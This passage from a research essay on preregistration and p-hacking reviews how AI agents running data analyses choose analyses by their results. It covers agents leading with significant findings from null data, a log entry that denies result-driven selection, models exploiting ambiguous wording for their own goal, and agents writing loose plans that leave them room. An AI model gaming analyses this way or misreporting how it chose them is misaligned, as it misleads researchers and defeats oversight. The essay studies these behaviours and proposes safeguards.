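The rules on the right are not always the best ones, but readers can see them and object to them. For example, counting unreadable answers as dishonest penalises a training method that only damages a model's formatting.

### Outliers

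*Big little lies* (Stefan and Schönbrodt, 2023) simulated 12 ways of p-hacking, including several that a vague exclusion rule permits. The simulations used data with no real effect, a 5% significance threshold, and samples of 30 to 300, with each scenario repeated 30,000 times. The simulated researchers knew only a limited number of methods and tried them by hand.

The simulated researcher could use up to 12 techniques to detect outliers, adjust their cut-offs, and apply them to the predictor, the outcome or both. Trying three techniques chosen at random gave a false-positive rate of about 15%, and trying all 12 gave almost 30%. Larger samples did little to reduce false positives when the researcher tried all 12. These figures are probably too low for agents, because they assume that researchers work by hand, whereas an agent can write a script that tries every technique.

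Stefan and Schönbrodt cite a 2012 survey in which 38.2% of respondents admitted deciding whether to exclude data after checking how doing so would affect the results. Researchers still add exclusions after preregistering their studies. Of the 27 preregistered studies that Claesen and colleagues checked, 12 used at least one exclusion criterion that was not in the plan, and only four of those fully disclosed it.

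An exclusion rule can be exact and still inflate false positives. In *Outlier Exclusion Procedures Must be Blind to the Researcher's Hypothesis*, André (2021) compared removing outliers across all the data with removing them separately within each experimental condition. Both are common, but removing them within conditions produced false-positive rates as high as 43%. If one group happens to score lower than the other, a high score in that group may count as an outlier there but not in the data as a whole. Removing it widens the difference between the groups.

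André's remedy is to use only rules that ignore which condition each observation came from. *Outliers May Not Be Automatically Removed* (Karch, 2024) shows that these rules can also produce misleading results. When one group truly scores higher, a rule applied across both groups mostly removes high values from the higher group and low values from the lower one, which shrinks the difference. In one simulation with a large true effect, removing values more than two standard deviations from the mean made the estimate 18% too small, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 56% of the time. If the groups have the same average but one is more variable, such rules can also raise the false-positive rate. Karch recommends keeping the outliers and using statistical methods that extreme values do not distort.

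Another reply to André, *The Appropriateness of Outlier Exclusion Approaches Depends on the Expected Contamination*, defends excluding outliers within each condition when excluding them across conditions would worsen selection bias. A plan to remove outliers therefore needs a reason as well as a cut-off, and the reason depends on what is likely to produce the extreme values.

### Attention checks

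Online surveys often include a question that tells people to tick a particular box. People who fail it can differ from everyone else, so excluding them can change the makeup of the sample. In *Standard experimental paradigm designs and data exclusion practices in cognitive psychology*, the 33 people who failed the attention criterion differed significantly from the 919 included participants on eight of ten questionnaires, covering traits such as anxiety, impulsivity and self-control.

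The strictness of an attention check can also affect the result. *Psychological features of dispute content and public acceptance of AI* compared three samples: people who passed both attention checks, people who passed at least one, and everybody. The broad pattern of answers was the same in all three, but the estimated effects differed markedly.

The danger is greater when the treatment affects who fails a check. If one version of a survey is more boring than the other, excluding inattentive people leaves two groups that are no longer comparable, even though the researchers assigned people at random. In *How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results*, Varaine (2023) describes an experiment in which dropping people who had failed a question about the treatment appeared to confirm a hypothesis that is probably false.

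Green Lab, Donald Green's research group at Columbia University, has a default rule for inattentive participants. The lab excludes them only if nothing about the treatment would make inattention more common in one group and three statistical checks find no sign that the exclusion has made the groups differ. It also reports the results for the full sample.

### Incomplete records

A plan that names a method for missing data may still leave many choices open. Multiple imputation, for example, fills each gap with several plausible values. Kahan and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses it still has to choose which variables to predict the missing values from, how to include them, what kind of statistical model to use, how many completed datasets to create and how to combine them. With three reasonable sets of variables, two kinds of model and two numbers of datasets, "we will use multiple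 imputation" permits 12 analyses. The method also draws values at random, so unless the plan fixes the random seed (the number that determines the draws), the researcher can rerun the analysis and get a slightly different p-value.

Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated researchers who chose among up to ten ways of handling missing data. When 5% of values were missing, the false-positive rate rose only slightly, and trying more methods hardly mattered. The effect was much larger when 20% were missing. Imputation fills gaps using trends in the observed data, so imputing many values can make a weak trend look stronger.

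Rules with several branches can leave gaps between the branches. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Pre-Analysis Plans* offers model wording for handling missing survey answers. Under this wording, researchers first test whether missing answers are related to the treatment. If the p-value is below 0.05, they report the range of results that the missing answers could have produced. If it is 0.5 or more, they replace each missing answer with an average. The 0.5 is presumably a typo for 0.05, but researchers who copy the text have no rule for p-values in between, which would occur 45% of the time if missingness were unrelated to the treatment. The same example also leaves a decision to judgment by telling researchers to "consider dropping" questions that more than 10% of people fail to answer.

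### Crashed and malformed runs

A machine-learning run can fail because the training method made it unstable, or for an unrelated reason, such as the computer losing power. Excluding runs that failed because of the method removes evidence against it. The agent may not be able to tell which cause applies, and if it has already seen the scores, it has an incentive to blame the bad ones on the computer.

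Laboratory scientists have a similar problem with failed experiments. *Addressing selective reporting of experiments through predefined exclusion criteria* suggests preregistering the criteria for judging whether an experiment was sound. Scientists often judge this from controls, parts of an experiment whose correct outcome is known. The agent could do the same by giving every model twenty trivial questions and setting a minimum score for a valid run. But if the new method makes models worse at trivial questions, this rule would exclude the method's failures, much as an attention check can.

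A safer plan is to count failures in both groups and report how much they could change each group's average. If scores range from 0 to 100 and one of a group's five runs has no score, the group's average could lie anywhere in a 20-point range. That range is often too wide to be useful, which is a good reason to restart crashed runs where possible.

### Optional covariates

Adjusting for covariates can make an estimate more precise, but choosing them after seeing the data gives a researcher more chances of a significant result. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulation, a researcher with three covariates ran six tests: one without covariates, three with a single covariate each, and two with combinations. False-positive rates rose most when the covariates were related to the outcome, which is also when researchers have the best reason to adjust for them.

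*In Praise of Moderation* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical study of an after-school programme's effect on arrests. The plan lists race, gender and socioeconomic status as covariates. The researchers later realise that policing varies across the city, and the programme has a significant effect only when they also adjust for location. Their reason for adjusting is sensible, but readers cannot know whether they would have thought of it if the planned analysis had found a significant effect. Banerjee and colleagues recommend reporting both results and saying which one was planned.

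A plan can also specify a procedure for choosing covariates instead of listing them. For example, an algorithm can find the variables that best predict the treatment or the outcome, and the analysis then adjusts for all of them. This procedure binds the researcher if the plan gives the candidate variables and the algorithm's settings.

### Sample sizes stated as a minimum

A researcher who has promised "at least 100 people" could test after 100, and again after every further 100 up to 500. If there is no real effect, at least one of these tests will be significant about 14% of the time. Stefan and Schönbrodt note that a researcher with unlimited resources would eventually be certain to get a significant result.

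Researchers can exceed a planned sample size innocently. *Split-Brain Babies?*, a study of infants' vision, included data collected after the planned sample size was reached. It reported that preliminary results had not influenced when collection stopped, but readers cannot check this. A closing date for data collection would have avoided the problem, and it also suits researchers who cannot predict how many people will respond.

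Researchers can analyze their data early if they use a stricter significance threshold. Testing at 100 people and again at 200, with a threshold of about 0.029 each time, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

### Counting the permitted analyses

In the honesty plan, the agent can base its main result on any of ten benchmarks. It can use all the tasks, only the easy ones, or only the hard ones. It can also choose among four readings of "anomalous" and either drop missing answers or count them as dishonest. The plan therefore permits 10 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 240 analyses.

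The true number is higher, because the plan also leaves other choices open, such as the statistical test. But some of the 240 analyses may be identical for a given dataset. If no run meets any of the four definitions of "anomalous", all four definitions keep the same runs, and only 60 different analyses remain.

If the method had no effect and the 240 analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be more than 99.999% (1 − 0.95^240). But the analyses reuse the same models and many of the same answers, so their results tend to be correlated. Stefan and Schönbrodt show how such overlap matters with a researcher who tries several kinds of p-hacking in turn on one dataset. Trying three outlier techniques raised the false-positive rate by 10 percentage points when it was the only kind of p-hacking used, but by only 3.5 points after the researcher had tried different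 imputations, transformations and versions of a questionnaire.

To estimate the risk roughly in the honesty study, suppose each benchmark has a 10% chance of producing at least one false positive across its 24 analyses. If the ten benchmarks are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in the whole study is 1 − 0.90^10, or about 65%. The chance would be lower if the benchmarks were correlated, and higher if the exclusions changed the results more.

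The agent could calculate the rate for its own data instead of guessing, using a permutation test like the one in specification curve analysis. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 252 ways, so running all 240 analyses on each division takes about 60,000 short calculations.

### The cost of foreseeing problems

Writing about field experiments in economics, Banerjee and colleagues argue that nobody can foresee everything that might go wrong with a study, and that trying to do so takes a lot of work. According to Development Impact, a World Bank blog, researchers were bound to listen because the group included editors of several leading journals.

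A government or charity may be ready to start a programme only at a particular time. Researchers who spend the weeks before then planning for every contingency have less time to test survey questions or check the code that assigns people to groups, and they often cannot fix mistakes in either once the experiment has begun. Ignoring unlikely problems is also risky, because there are so many of them. If fifty independent problems each have a 2% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 64%. If journals discount every analysis that was not in the plan, researchers may simplify a promising experiment or abandon it.

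Banerjee and colleagues recommend short plans that admit uncertainty. They regard a plan as a record of the researchers' intentions, not as a binding contract.

This is a convincing argument against punishing researchers for every deviation, but it does not justify vague wording. Researchers who write an exact rule and later have good reason to break it can report both analyses. Banerjee and colleagues favour short plans partly because short plans encourage precision. They advise researchers who cannot yet choose an outcome measure to list the candidates and the information they will use to decide. They also consider detailed plans especially valuable when somebody involved has a large stake in the result, as a company testing its own training method does. Time also constrains the honesty study less, because the agent does not depend on a government's timetable and can repeat a failed run.

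### General rules and laboratory defaults

One way to reduce the effort is to write rules about the state of the data instead of the cause of the problem. "We will include every run that has a score, and restart every run that does not" covers power cuts, full disks and faults that nobody has imagined. A set of conditions can end with "in all other cases, we will keep the data", which would have closed the gap in EGAP's example. A general rule will sometimes lead to a silly result, and the researchers then have to report a deviation.

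Researchers can also write their usual rules once, as standard operating procedures, and apply them to every study. Lin and Green (2016) recommend this in *Standard Operating Procedures* to cover choices that a study's plan leaves out. Under Green Lab's own procedures, the group does not delete values just because they are very large or small, unless a plan specifies otherwise. If no more than 10% of a covariate's values are missing, it replaces them with the overall average. If more are missing, it fills the gaps with a constant and adds a variable that marks which values were missing.

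Few plans use such defaults, although reusing them takes little work after the first study. The Psych Transparency Guide's *Preregistration* notes that defaults help only with problems the laboratory has already anticipated. Defaults also change over time, so a plan needs to identify the version it relies on. Otherwise, the researchers could later choose whichever version suits them.

### Exclusions decided blind

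When no rule covers a problem, someone who cannot see the results can decide how to handle it. Green Lab uses a "blind jury" of colleagues. For example, if a new source of background data turns up after the experiment has begun, the jury decides which variables to include without seeing the estimated effects or anything that might suggest whether including a variable would increase them.

In clinical trials, according to *Addressing researcher fraud*, staff check and correct the data and then lock the database before anyone reveals which patients received the treatment. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends shuffling the values, which removes relationships between variables but preserves the extreme values and the amount of missing data. Ideally, an independent "data guardian" does the shuffling. Researchers can then use the shuffled data to find problems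 and write rules for handling them before they learn the results.

For two experiments in *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing*, the researchers chose their exclusion criteria after collecting the data, but with the experimental conditions hidden. They then registered the criteria before running the analysis.

A plan that leaves exclusions to a blind jury prevents p-hacking through those exclusions, because the jury cannot favour a result it does not know. The plan is still not strictly binding, since two juries might decide differently. In the honesty study, the jury could examine the training records with the scores and method names removed. The agent could not serve on the jury if it had trained the models and seen their scores. If the method leaves a recognisable pattern in the records, the jury might guess which runs used it, so whoever prepares the files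 has to remove that pattern too.

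## How AI agents choose when the analysis is open

The honesty plan permits at least 240 analyses, but the harm depends on how the agent chooses among them. If each analysis is valid on its own, an agent that always used the same one, or drew one at random, would still have a false-positive rate of about 5%. An agent that ran them all and reported the most impressive result would have a far higher rate. An agent might also twist the plan's wording to suit its purpose. Experiments have produced evidence that AI models vary their analyses by accident, choose analyses by their results, and read instructions in self-serving ways.

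### Significant results from data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary programme that helps people find work. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. A codebook fixed the type of regression, but the agents could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables. The researchers asked the agents for "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study, and told them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

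A test chosen in advance would have been significant in about 5% of these trials. The four agents led their reports with a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Another AI model read the opening of each of these reports, with the statistics hidden, to check whether the opening gave a concrete reason to doubt the finding. The last column of the table combines the two figures.

| Agent | Reports that lead with p ≤ 0.05 | Share of those with no concrete reason for doubt in the opening | Share of all reports with both faults |
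|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna (OpenAI) | 97 of 99 | 85% | 83% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol (OpenAI) | 88 of 100 | 70% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 74 of 100 | 31% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 52 of 97 | 35% | 19% |

The last column better indicates how often these reports would mislead a hurried reader. Opus led with a significant result in just over half of its reports, but in 54% of those it warned near the start that the finding did not hold up, for instance because it failed a correction for multiple tests. Luna gave such a warning in 1% of its reports that led with a significant result. Calling a finding exploratory did not by itself count as a warning.

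The high false positive rates came from choosing the analysis and testing it on the same data, not from flaws in the individual analyses. When Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written for similar trials and ran them on new data with no effects, the results were significant only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time. Nine outcomes at two dates make 18 tests, which would produce at least one false positive 60% of the time if they were independent, even without any subgroup analyses.

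Simulated data might tempt agents more than real data would, so the researchers also used data from three published experiments, on workplace wellness, mothers' decisions about work, and ethical shopping. They shuffled the treatment assignments or invented a treatment, so it could have no effect. Luna still reported a significant result for 97% of the 102 datasets.

All three of those experiments had been preregistered, but Gunsilius and colleagues kept the plans from the agent because a plan would have obstructed the behaviour they wanted to study. Their figures therefore describe agents with no plan. A vague plan would leave an agent fewer analyses to choose from and would probably lower the rates, but this experiment doesn't measure by how much.

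### The selection multiplier

Because an agent is a program, researchers can restart it with the same instructions and different data to see whether it makes the same choice. Gunsilius and colleagues use these repeated runs to calculate a selection multiplier. The multiplier is the probability that the agent picks an analysis when that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did in the original study, divided by the probability that the agent picks it overall.

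The multiplier leads directly to a corrected p-value. Let *q* be the analysis the agent reported, *u* its p-value on the real data, and *p_q* the p-value it would give on a new dataset. Suppose the null hypothesis of *q* is true. Because readers see *q* only when the agent picks it, the corrected p-value has to be the probability that *p_q* is *u* or less on datasets where the agent picks *q*. By Bayes' rule,

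Pr( *p_q* ≤ *u* | agent picks *q* ) = Pr( *p_q* ≤ *u* ) × Pr( agent picks *q* | *p_q* ≤ *u* ) / Pr( agent picks *q* ).

The first factor on the right is simply *u*, because a valid p-value falls at or below 0.05 in 5% of datasets with no effect, at or below 0.01 in 1%, and so on. The remaining ratio is the multiplier, λ(*u*). This gives the formula in the paper:

corrected p-value = *u* × λ(*u*).

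If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, the multiplier is 1 and the p-value does not change. If the agent picks *q* only when *q*'s p-value is *u* or less, the multiplier is 1/*u* and the corrected p-value is 1, so the result provides no evidence.

One of the paper's examples, which serves as a check, is an agent that picks *q* with probability 1 − *p_q* and otherwise reports something else. Averaged over all datasets, it picks *q* half the time. When *p_q* is at most *u*, its average value is *u*/2, so the agent picks *q* with probability 1 − *u*/2. The multiplier is (1 − *u*/2) / (1/2) = 2 − *u*, and the corrected p-value is 2*u* − *u*². A reported p-value of 0.05 becomes 0.0975, which is also the chance of at least one false positive in two independent tests at the 0.05 level.

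With a real agent, researchers have to estimate these probabilities. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's original program on each one, which takes almost no time. They sort the subsamples into a favourable group, where the p-value is *u* or less, and an unfavourable group. They then restart the agent on subsamples from both groups and measure how often it settles on the same analysis, *q*. This rate is *a*₁ in the favourable group and *a*₀ in the unfavourable group. If there is no effect, favourable datasets make up a share *u* of all datasets, so the agent's overall rate of picking *q* is *u* × *a*₁ + (1 − *u*) × *a*₀.

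### An agent that denied choosing by results

Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries and a request written as if by a researcher whose team worked with pro-immigration groups. The researcher asked whether people in countries with more immigration supported the welfare state less, and told the agent to try a few reasonable approaches and lead with the most compelling finding.

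Luna ran the same regression on six survey questions about welfare. After the first, it noted in its log that running the others was a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". It then led with the question about support for the unemployed because that one had "the clearest negative estimate". Support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher (p = 0.0123).

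The researchers restarted Luna on 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable subsamples. It chose the same analysis 79 times in the favourable group (15.8%) and 32 times in the unfavourable one (6.4%). Its overall rate was therefore

0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064 = 0.0652,

which makes the multiplier 0.158 / 0.0652 = 2.42. Multiplying 0.0123 by 2.42 gives a corrected p-value of about 0.0298. Gunsilius and colleagues report 0.0299, presumably because they started from a less rounded p-value.

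The finding still holds after the correction, but the evidence for it is weaker than Luna reported. The log entry may accurately describe that one step, but it describes the whole analysis poorly because the final choice depended on the results. Luna did not select in the direction its client would have liked, since all six estimates were negative and it looked no further. It favoured the clearest result, regardless of which side of the debate that helped.

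### Limits and costs of the correction

The replay test assumes that an agent selects in much the same way on a subsample as on the full data. In the immigration study, each subsample contained 16 of the 46 countries, a much larger share than the mathematical proof assumes. The method also relies on the agent to describe its own analysis accurately. It covers only the agent's choices, so if a person reads the first report, rewords the prompt and tries again, replaying the final prompt will not detect that added selection.

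In the simulated trials with no effects, the correction cut Luna's false-positive rate from 98% to 5.1%. The median multiplier in these trials was about 19, which would turn a p-value of 0.01 into 0.19. But for 19 of the 99 analyses, Luna never repeated its choice in 640 attempts, so the researchers could not estimate a multiplier.

A binding plan requires fewer runs of the agent and detects effects more often than the replay test. Gunsilius and colleagues ran another set of trials in which the programme did raise employment after 12 months. A test of that outcome, chosen in advance, detected the smaller of two effects in 79% of trials, while the replay test detected an effect in 50% and needed 240 extra runs of the agent for each trial. For the larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%. The comparison somewhat favours the plan because it named an outcome that the programme changed, whereas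 a planned test of psychological distress would have found no effect.

### Agents that did not select

One agent in the same paper showed no sign of selecting. In a 1994 study, David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage, using neighbouring Pennsylvania for comparison. Gunsilius and colleagues gave these data to several agents and asked them to lead with the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses they could justify.

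The three OpenAI models tested had multipliers between 1.7 and 2.0. Luna, for example, repeated its original analysis in 12.6% of favourable subsamples and 7.2% of unfavourable ones, and the correction raised its p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. The two stronger models had corrected p-values just above 0.05. Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its analysis in 90.2% of favourable subsamples and 90.4% of unfavourable ones, so its multiplier was 1.00.

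Sonnet's logs suggest a reason. In 97% of its runs, it declined to lead with the most compelling result. In one of them, it had looked at the data about 30 times but wrote that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Sonnet also mentioned Card and Krueger by name in 19% of runs, so it might have been repeating a published method from memory. To test this, the researchers disguised the data by changing names, years and scales. Sonnet then repeated its analysis less often, but the rates in the two groups remained almost equal (77.7% and 77.2%).

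Sonnet can p-hack. In 100 simulated trials of a programme that did nothing, it led with a significant result in 74. Those trials offered 18 outcomes and no reason to prefer any of them, whereas the restaurant study had one question, one design and a few ways to measure employment, which gave Sonnet an obvious default.

When agents did choose analyses for their results, a reviewer would have had trouble noticing. Luna had four main ways to measure employment, and it chose each one at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result as when it did not. Yet an AI reviewer that saw the methods without the results judged 98.5% of Luna's analyses sound. An analysis can be sound even if the agent picked it for its result, so checking analyses one at a time cannot expose this kind of selection.

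Some agents tried to make up for their searches by correcting for multiple tests, but they never returned the corrected p-value as their finding. Their counts of the tests they had run were also erratic, ranging from 12 to 1,252 across Sol's 200 analyses of shuffled versions of the restaurant data.

### Variation between runs

Two runs of an agent can differ even with the same data and prompt, because language models generate text partly at random. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran Luna another 20 times on the full immigration data, 13 runs led with the original analysis and seven with something else.

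Variation of this kind does not by itself raise the false-positive rate, but running the agent ten times and keeping the best report does. A person who does this is p-hacking even if the agent never selected anything, and all ten reports may comply with the same vague plan.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, measured the spread on a larger scale, with 4,946 runs of four models from 2025. The agents tested three hypotheses: that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, that AI assistance slows programmers down, and that people who watch more television news have political views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers specified the exact quantity to estimate, so the agents could not disagree by answering different questions. The agents still had to decide how to clean the data, what to adjust for and which statistical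 model to use.

Their conclusions conflicted anyway. For the television question, estimates ranged from negative to positive, even after an AI auditor removed runs with invented results or invalid methods. The team traced the differences to ordinary choices, such as the number of control variables and whether to pool several elections. A plan that specifies only the quantity to be estimated therefore leaves open choices that can change the result.

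Some of this spread came from the prompt, which Bertran and colleagues varied deliberately. They told some agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible, and instructed others to look for analyses that supported it. Moving from the most sceptical prompt to the one that most encouraged p-hacking raised the share of runs that supported the hypothesis by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming. Most of this increase came from the instruction to look for supporting analyses, while stating a belief about the hypothesis had only a modest effect.

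The auditor rejected 57% of the runs given the strongest instruction to search, compared with 23% of those given a neutral prompt. Screening caught many bad analyses, but the prompts still shifted the conclusions of the runs that passed. A limitation is that the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four analysts.

### Estimates and verdicts

An agent can also change its conclusions while barely changing its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy, and ran each agent 20 times under each prompt. The neutral prompt asked the agents to test the hypothesis. Another prompt told them to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

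| | Claude Code, neutral | Claude Code, told to find support | Codex, neutral | Codex, told to find support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates significantly in the predicted direction | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs concluding that the data support the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The changes in the estimates and in Codex's verdicts are small enough to be noise, but Claude Code's verdicts reversed. Claude Code typically ran dozens of regressions, and under either prompt a few of them supported the hypothesis. The instruction affected which regressions it based its conclusion on. Since it was doing what the user had asked, the experiment shows that an agent will select results on request. It is not evidence that Claude Code does so unprompted, and under the neutral prompt it rarely declared support.

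Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to missing decision rules. The agent wrote a research design before each analysis. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 designs included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. When Claude Code was required to find support, only eight of 20 designs included such a rule, and at least 10 of the 12 runs without one declared support.

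Their own numbers suggest that missing rules are only part of the explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 declared support, as the prompt requested, and 12 had no rule, so Claude Code declared support in at least six of the eight runs where it had written one. Under the neutral prompt, none of the 11 runs with a rule declared support. In three runs Claude Code loosened or stretched its rule. More often it seems to have ignored the rule, since only two of the 20 conclusions quoted one from the design.

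### Taking the convenient reading

An agent can choose an analysis based on the results it gives without misreading its instructions, because every analysis it considers may be a fair reading of them. This differs from a case where the agent understands what an instruction means but acts on another reading because that reading serves its goal.

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether models exploit ambiguity by giving them a goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one scenario, the model had a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and was told to keep as many as possible but comply with the user. The user then asked for "some". Meta's Llama-3.1-70B handed over exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, even when it had 10,000. When asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, it always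 answered correctly. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly, while several other models handed over more than one object.

Another scenario is closer to an ambiguous plan. A tax rule had the form "A and B or C", without commas, so a reader could group the first two conditions or the last two. The grouping that gave the lower tax varied, so a model that always chose the same one would have done no better than average. Choi and colleagues found that some models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B, tended to switch to whichever reading gave the lower tax.

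A research plan can easily contain such a sentence. "We will exclude participants who failed the attention check and answered quickly or left questions blank" might remove everyone who left questions blank, or only those who also failed the check. Both readings are fair, so an agent that switched between them to suit its results would stay within the plan. Handing over one ring is more like a deviation, since few people would accept that "some gold rings" meant one.

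Newer models have replaced all the models Choi and colleagues tested, so the results show that language models can behave this way, but not how often current agents do. The researchers also gave the models the conflicting goal in their instructions, and the models were not analysing data. A request for a compelling finding could create a similar conflict with an approved plan. But to show that an agent had misread a plan on purpose, researchers would need the same two pieces of evidence: a separate test of how it understands the wording, and a change in its reading when the rewards change.

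### Why the results differ

Rewording a prompt can change an AI agent's analysis more than openly pressuring it. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026), Asher and co-authors had two coding agents analyse data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. According to Balani and Panda's *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), the agents refused when the prompt asked outright for significant results, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed stable. When a prompt presented the search for significant results as a way of reporting uncertainty, they tried one specification after another. The more flexible the study's design, the more they inflated the results.

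This helps reconcile the other experiments. A request for "one compelling, defensible finding" sounds like something a colleague would normally ask, so agents that would refuse to p-hack may not recognise it as an invitation to p-hack. Forbidding p-hacking is therefore weak protection if the rest of the prompt rewards a striking result.

The task matters too. Balani and Panda gave a language model finished summaries of results instead of data, so it had no alternative analyses to search through. When told to look hard for signs of significance in a large study that had clearly found no effect, the model never misstated the conclusion in 30 attempts, although another model judged that its tone was not neutral in 27 of them. Pressure to be sceptical led to more errors. When the prompt demanded brutal criticism of a study with a genuine effect, the model wrongly cast doubt on the effect in 29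 of 30 responses.

Differences between models can appear and vanish within months. In July 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou reported that agents posing as supporters or opponents of immigration tended to find results that suited their persona. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the experiment after correcting errors in the data file. With the original model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result: 13 of 18 opponents found a significant negative effect of immigration on support for welfare, and 9 of 19 supporters found a positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its persona. But Luna also found significance in 97 of 99 trials with no effects, so although it was harder to steer with a persona, it selected significant results no less.

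Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, studied how well such weaknesses carry over from one model to the next when researchers use language models to label data, not to run whole studies. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models, in two tasks where any finding would be false. One task was to spot AI-written peer reviews among reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. The other was to judge from food diaries which of two ordinary days had fewer calories. When a combination produced a false finding with one model, it failed to do so with the next release in 74% of cases for the reviews and 73% for the diaries.

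The diary figure is less impressive than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of about 100 answers. A model that guessed at random would reach that threshold about 31% of the time, so roughly 69% of false findings would fail to recur by chance. The review result does not have this weakness, because a model that labelled the reviews correctly would never call one AI-written.

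According to Gunsilius and colleagues, a 2026 analysis by Queen and Zou found that most published findings about language models fade or disappear within 15 months. The rates in Gunsilius and colleagues' table will presumably become outdated just as fast, which is why they designed the replay test to work without any theory of how agents behave. A laboratory that wants to know whether its current agent selects analyses based on their results has to test that agent with the prompt and kind of data it will receive.

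## When the agent that runs the study also writes the plan

An agent can choose among analyses only where the plan leaves the choice open. When the agent also writes the plan, it decides which choices to leave open. In the honesty study, the agent's plan did not define an anomalous run, and the same agent would later decide which runs were anomalous.

The case for worrying about this has four premises:

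1. A plan can look complete and still leave choices open.
2. An agent rewarded for approved plans and attractive findings gains from open choices.
3. The agent can often tell which choices will matter, from earlier data or cheap trial runs.
4. A reviewer cannot tell a gap that protects the agent from an oversight.

If all four hold, an agent can get approval for a plan whose few gaps are where they help the agent most, and the approval will make the result look better tested than it is. No published study seems to have tested the whole argument, or scored agent-written preregistrations choice by choice as Bakker and colleagues scored human-written ones. The evidence is indirect and comes from agents' research designs, analyses and finished papers.

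### Plans that look complete

Many preregistrations written by people look complete but leave choices open. Plans written by agents may not have this problem. A detailed plan takes a person weeks to write, but an agent can list as many exclusion rules as readers are willing to read.

The research designs in Alizadeh and colleagues' study of immigration and social policy come closest to a test. Nobody had to approve these designs. Alizadeh and colleagues estimated how many statistical models each design implied by multiplying its number of outcomes by its number of ways to measure immigration. They did the same for 20 human teams that had worked on the same question.

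| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of models planned | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Plans with at least 12 models | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Models run for each one planned | 1.8 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Fewest and most models run | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |

The agents planned more models than the people did, but their plans did not keep them to a set number. Every Claude Code run fitted more models than its design specified. Codex runs fitted the planned number on average, but only because some that fitted dozens of models offset three that fitted just two. Fitting extra models did not violate a design unless the design ruled them out.

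The longer designs also often lacked a rule for reaching a verdict. Nearly half of Claude Code's designs under the neutral prompt had no such rule, and none of Codex's 20 designs had an explicit section for one. A plan to run twenty models without a rule for reaching a verdict has the same weakness as a long list of outcomes.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, describes a more basic problem. Some systems produce hypotheses that sound scientific but do not imply any particular experiment. The survey also lists the checks that current systems most often omit, including preregistering the main comparison and disclosing every test they tried.

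A single gap in a plan can be enough to let an agent choose its result. Suppose an agent wrote specific and precise rules for 28 of the 29 choices on Bakker's scale, scoring 2 on each, and didn't say how it would treat outliers. Its plan would average 1.93 out of 3, well above the best human plan in that study (1.47). But if the result depended on the outliers, the agent could still choose the result by choosing how to treat them.

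### What an agent gains from an open choice

Suppose an agent earns a reward only if a reviewer approves its plan and the study then produces an attractive finding. If *a* is the chance of approval and *f* is the chance of an attractive finding under that plan, the agent's expected reward is proportional to *a* × *f*.

For a training method that does nothing, *f* is 5% under a binding plan and, on the rough estimate for the honesty plan, about 65% under a loose one. A loose plan therefore gives the agent a better chance of winning approval and reporting a finding, unless the reviewer approves binding plans more than 13 times as often as loose ones. The advantage shrinks if some of the methods work. Suppose half of them do, and a study of a working method detects the effect 80% of the time under a binding plan and turns up something to report 95% of the time under a loose one. The overall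 chance of a finding is then 42.5% with a binding plan and 80% with a loose one, so the reviewer could cancel the advantage by approving binding plans about twice as often as loose ones.

A developer could build such a reward into reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A laboratory could also create one by accident if it tries several planning prompts and keeps the one whose studies most often end in a publishable result, because this may select for loose plans. A reward that also depended on whether findings held up in new data would weaken the incentive to write loose plans, since false positives would usually fail that test.

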